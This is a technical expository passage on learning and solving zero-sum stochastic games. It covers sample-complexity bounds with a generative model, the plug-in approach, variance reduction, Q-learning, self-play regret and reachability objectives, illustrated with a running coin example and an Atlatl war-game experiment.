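According to Soleymani and Farina, two other problems are equivalent to mean-payoff games without chance, so they now have polynomial algorithms too. One is solving energy games, in which a player must keep a running total, such as the charge of a battery, from falling below zero. The other is the max-atom problem, which asks whether a set of inequalities of the form max(x, y) + c ≥ z has a solution. Model checking for the modal μ-calculus, a logic for describing how a system may behave over time, also now has a polynomial algorithm because it reduces to parity games.

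The lemma on fixed points also applies to simultaneous-move games with discounting, because Shapley's operator is a contraction too. A computer can therefore approximate the values of these games in polynomial time, although comparing them exactly with a threshold is as hard as before. The new methods do not help find stationary equilibria in games that are not zero-sum, because the values of those games are not the fixed point of a contraction.

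## How much data does it take to learn good play when the rules are unknown?

The methods so far start from a complete description of the game. Suppose instead that the players know the states, actions, rewards and γ but can learn about the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) only from random samples. Unknown rewards would add little to the number of samples needed, because learning them takes fewer samples than learning the transitions, by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) (Cui and Yang, 2020, *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game*).

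The amount of data needed depends on how the learner gets its samples. With a generative model, such as a simulator, the learner can sample a next state for any state and action, any number of times. A learner who has to play the game sees only the states that play reaches. In both cases, the sample complexity is the number of samples sufficient to find, with high probability, policies that secure the value to within ε.

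### One unknown coin

Suppose the only unknown in the running example is the coin toss after "return", and a fraction q of the sampled tosses lead back to A. The natural approach is to solve the game as if q were the true probability. Min should choose "return" for every q, and going then gives Max 0.8/(1 − 0.64q), which is more than the 1 from stopping when q is above 0.3125. So the calculation gives the right policies unless q falls below 0.3125, which happens about 6% of the time with 20 tosses and 0.3% of the time with 50.

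Estimating the value takes more data. When q is near 1/2, an error in estimating q produces an error about 1.1 times as large in the estimate of v(A), so it takes about 3,000 tosses to reduce the standard error of that estimate to 0.01.

### The bound for a generative model

For games with rewards between 0 and 1, Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, gave an algorithm that needs about

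1/((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples for each state-action pair, leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 this is 10⁵, so a game with 1,000 states and ten actions in each would need about a billion samples. Values in such a game can be as large as 10, so ε = 0.1 is 1% of the range. At γ = 0.99 the same ε requires 10⁸ samples per pair, but values can then be as large as 100, and an error of 1% of the range requires only 10⁶.

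No algorithm can do much better, because every MDP is a turn-based game and some MDPs need this many samples. The usual reference for this lower bound is a 2013 paper by Azar and colleagues. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in its proof and give a new proof for learners that fix the number of samples per pair in advance. For learners that choose each sample based on earlier ones, they cite a 2020 lower bound that grows in the same way with 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε.

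Zurek and Chen also proved that for MDPs

37² · ln(16SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples per pair are enough, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions in each and δ the permitted probability of failure. This matches their lower bound up to a constant factor, but the factor is enormous. With 1,000 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the upper bound is 2.3 billion samples per pair and the lower bound is 17. We therefore know how the requirement grows much better than we know its size.

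### Where the savings come from

A simple method is to run value iteration, replacing each expected next value with an average over fresh samples. Errors build up over about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so each round must be accurate to about (1 − γ)ε. Next-state values can differ by up to 1/(1 − γ), so this accuracy takes about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples per state-action pair in each round, or 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) over all rounds. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁷ samples per pair. This produces a table of values, and by the greedy-policy bound, a policy derived from the table may lose 18 times the table's error. To be sure of a loss below ε, the table must be 18 times as accurate, which takes 324 times as many samples.

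Sidford and colleagues use variance reduction to avoid drawing a full set of new samples in every round. For each reference table of values, their algorithm uses many samples once to estimate the expected next value. In later rounds it estimates only how much that expectation has changed. In the running example, the state after "return" is worth either v(A) or 0. If the reference table gives A the value 1.12 and the current table gives it 1.176, the change is either 0.056 or 0. The change varies about 21 times less than the value, so about 430 times fewer tosses give the same accuracy. The algorithm computes a new reference table each time the error halves. Each table needs four times as many samples as the previous one, so the last table uses most of the samples.

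A more careful count of the errors reduces the data needed by another factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the next state's value cannot be highly uncertain at every step. The one-step variances along a play, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most 1/(1 − γ)². This total is spread over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the typical one-step variance is at most about 1/(1 − γ), instead of the 1/(1 − γ)² assumed in the simple count.

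Monotone updates avoid the loss that comes from using the greedy policy. To find a policy for Min, the algorithm starts with a table of values that are too high in every state, and it adds a safety margin to each sampled estimate to keep them too high. It changes an entry, and Min's action there, only when the new estimate is lower. With high probability, one step of play against Min's stored policy, with the next state valued by the table, then never gives Max more than the current state's entry. By the monotonicity argument used for strategy iteration, Max can never earn more than the table's values against that policy. If the final table is within ε of the true values, Min's policy therefore guarantees a result within ε of them. A second run with the roles reversed finds a policy for Max.

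The corresponding proof for MDPs measures errors against the optimal policy, using an inequality that fails when one player minimizes at some states and the other maximizes at the rest. Sidford and colleagues instead measure errors against a pair of policies that changes over time and is used only in the proof. They also considered learning by strategy iteration, but under the best analysis it would need to solve on the order of 1/(1 − γ) MDPs, which would take more samples.

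### Estimate the game, then solve it

The method used on the coin is called the plug-in approach. The learner draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the resulting game by any method, such as strategy iteration. Cui and Yang proved that this needs no more samples than the algorithm of Sidford and colleagues, up to logarithmic factors, provided the learner first adds a tiny random amount to each reward. Their guarantee also holds for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ), while the earlier one holds only for ε below 1.

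The proof is harder than the method because the solution of the estimated game depends on the samples. An average over samples is reliable for a table of values chosen in advance, but in the estimated game an action may look best only because its samples were lucky. To remove this dependence, Cui and Yang take one state-action pair at a time and replace its estimated transition with a loop back to the same state with reward u. This modified game doesn't use the pair's samples, and for the right u it has the same values as the estimated game. The right u is unknown, but checking a fine grid of candidates is enough.

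When two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in u could change the optimal policy, so the method adds random amounts to the rewards. Raising the reward for one action raises the value of the other actions in that state at most γ times as fast, because they benefit only if play later returns to the state. Two actions can therefore be nearly tied only for a narrow range of added amounts, which a random amount will probably miss.

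If the best action in every state beats the second best by at least Δ, about 1/((1 − γ)³Δ²) samples per pair are enough to find the optimal policies exactly. In the running example Δ is 3/17, or 1/17 after dividing the rewards by 3 to fit the range from 0 to 1. The formula then gives about 36,000 samples per pair. In the example 50 tosses were almost always enough, but the formula has to cover the hardest game with the same γ and Δ.

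The second player adds almost nothing to these counts because only one player acts in each state. A turn-based game therefore has one unknown distribution per state-action pair, as many as an MDP of the same size.

### Learning when both players move at once

With simultaneous moves, each pair of actions has its own distribution over next states, so if Max has A actions in each state and Min has B, the plug-in approach must estimate AB distributions per state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of about H⁴S·AB/ε² samples in total for games that last H steps.

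The factor AB comes from the plug-in approach and can be avoided. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) replaces it with A + B for zero-sum games, which reduces the factor from 10,000 to 200 when both players have 100 actions. Chen and colleagues explain that the algorithm, Q-FTRL, collects data separately from each player's point of view and uses earlier results to decide what to sample next. It never needs an accurate estimate for every combination of actions. In an MDP, by contrast, sampling all state-action pairs equally is often good enough.

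### Q-learning

The plug-in approach stores an estimate of every transition probability. Q-learning stores only one number Q(s, a) for each state-action pair, an estimate of what the action is worth. After seeing action a in state s bring reward r and lead to s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · best Q(s′, ·) ],

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. "Best" means the largest entry if Max owns s′ and the smallest if Min does. Each update is a noisy, partial application of the Bellman operator to one entry.

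Michael Littman introduced minimax-Q, the two-player version of Q-learning, in 1994 for games with simultaneous moves. It keeps an entry for every pair of actions and replaces the best value at s′ with the value of the matrix game there. In a turn-based game this reduces to the rule above.

In discounted games the estimates converge to the true values if every state-action pair keeps appearing and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The first condition is easy to violate. Suppose all entries start at 0 in the running example and Max always takes the action with the higher entry. If Max tries "stop" first, the entry for "stop" rises above 0. Max then never tries "go", so the entry for "go" stays at 0.

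Anderson and colleagues proved that Q-learning with α = 1 and entries starting at 0 reaches the exact solution of an undiscounted turn-based game after finitely many updates if the game has no chance moves and always ends within a fixed time. In effect, Q-learning carries out backward induction in whatever order the samples arrive. States from which every move ends the game become correct once each of their actions has been updated, then the states just before them, and so on.

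In large games, the learner has to stop long before it has seen every state. With one player, this does limited damage. If the value estimates are consistent on the states that the final policy visits, they correctly predict what that policy earns, even if a better policy exists. With two players, the opponent can steer play into unexplored states, where the estimates are meaningless. For example, a chess program trained only against itself could meet an opening that it never plays.

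To reduce this risk, Anderson and colleagues have the learner play against a fixed collection of opponents as well as against itself. Training stops once no new states appear and the entries no longer change. The final policies earn at least what their Q-values predict against every opponent in the collection, but this is not guaranteed against other opponents.

One experiment tested this in Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, using a scenario with about a billion states and 16 hand-written opponents. After ordinary Q-learning, the red side earned less than its Q-values predicted against some of these opponents, though the blue side happened not to. When training included the opponents, it ended after about 500,000 episodes, and neither side earned less than predicted against any of the 16. At about 2.5 milliseconds per episode, this took around 20 minutes on a laptop processor. The resulting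 policies were more cautious and had lower predicted rewards. The experiment doesn't show how much a best response could gain against them.

### Regret in self-play

Without a simulator, the learner must also decide which parts of the game to visit. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that controls both players over many episodes of H steps each. Its regret is the exploitability of the two policies it used in each episode, summed over all episodes. If regret grows like √T after T steps, average exploitability falls towards zero.

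Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate for each action. The gap between them shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the action has been tried. Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, giving Max the action with the highest upper estimate and Min the action with the lowest lower estimate. If a chosen action is not good, trying it again corrects its estimate.

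When both players move at once, they use different tables, so the one-round game in each state is no longer zero-sum. The algorithm then has to find equilibria of general-sum matrix games, a PPAD-complete problem. In a turn-based game it only picks the largest or smallest number in a list, so it runs in polynomial time. The regret bounds, without constants and logarithms, are as follows, where S is the largest number of states at any step:

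| | Regret after T steps |
|---|---|
| Turn-based, Bai and Jin's algorithm | √(H³S²(A + B)T) |
| Simultaneous moves, same algorithm | √(H³S²ABT) |
| Lower bound for both | √(H²S(A + B)T) |

Consider reducing average exploitability to 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible total reward, in a turn-based game with H = 10 steps per episode, S = 100 states and ten actions per player. The algorithm's bound requires about 2 × 10¹² steps, while the lower bound is 2 × 10⁹. Bai and Jin closed this gap only for two-step turn-based games, and with a weaker kind of regret that compares each player with a single fixed alternative over all episodes.

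Later work has reduced the dependence on H. Over K episodes, Bai and Jin's bound grows like H²√K. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves a bound on expected regret that grows like H^1.5 · √K, with the same powers of H and K as the lower bound. It uses posterior sampling, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible games. In each episode, the learner draws one game from the distribution, plays that game's equilibrium and updates the distribution. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) also improves the dependence on H, by adding to Q-learning reference tables like those used in variance reduction.

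### Learning without a discount factor

The discounted bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so undiscounted games need another measure of how long the consequences of an action last. For MDPs scored by long-run average reward, Zurek and Chen showed that the plug-in approach needs about D/ε² samples per state-action pair, up to a logarithmic factor, where D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The nearest assumption for games is that each player can reach every state whatever policy the other follows. Bai and Jin point out that an earlier result on learning stochastic games relies on this assumption. It does not hold in chess, because captured pieces do not return to the board.

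If Max only wants to reach a target, no fixed number of samples is enough for every game of a given size, even when Max is the only player. Suppose Max has two actions. One moves to the target with probability one in a billion, the other moves to a losing state with the same probability, and otherwise both leave the state unchanged. Always choosing the right action wins with probability 1, but it takes around a billion tries to find out which one it is, and a smaller probability would require even more.

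*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) therefore assumes that the learners know a bound on the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps play takes to reach the target when it does reach it. In the example, that is a billion steps. With such a bound, the game can be cut off after a limited number of steps, and the number of samples needed is polynomial in the bound, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

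In this approach, the two players learn separately. Each sees the state only on their own turns and never sees the other's actions. They still have to cooperate during training, because if Min could move straight to the target and always did, Max would learn nothing about the rest of the game. Players can't see which of the opponent's states their actions lead to, so they can't estimate the transition probabilities. Instead, they work backwards from the last step, trying each action many times and playing the remaining steps with the policies they have already learned. To reach unfamiliar parts of the game, both temporarily treat unexplored states as targets.
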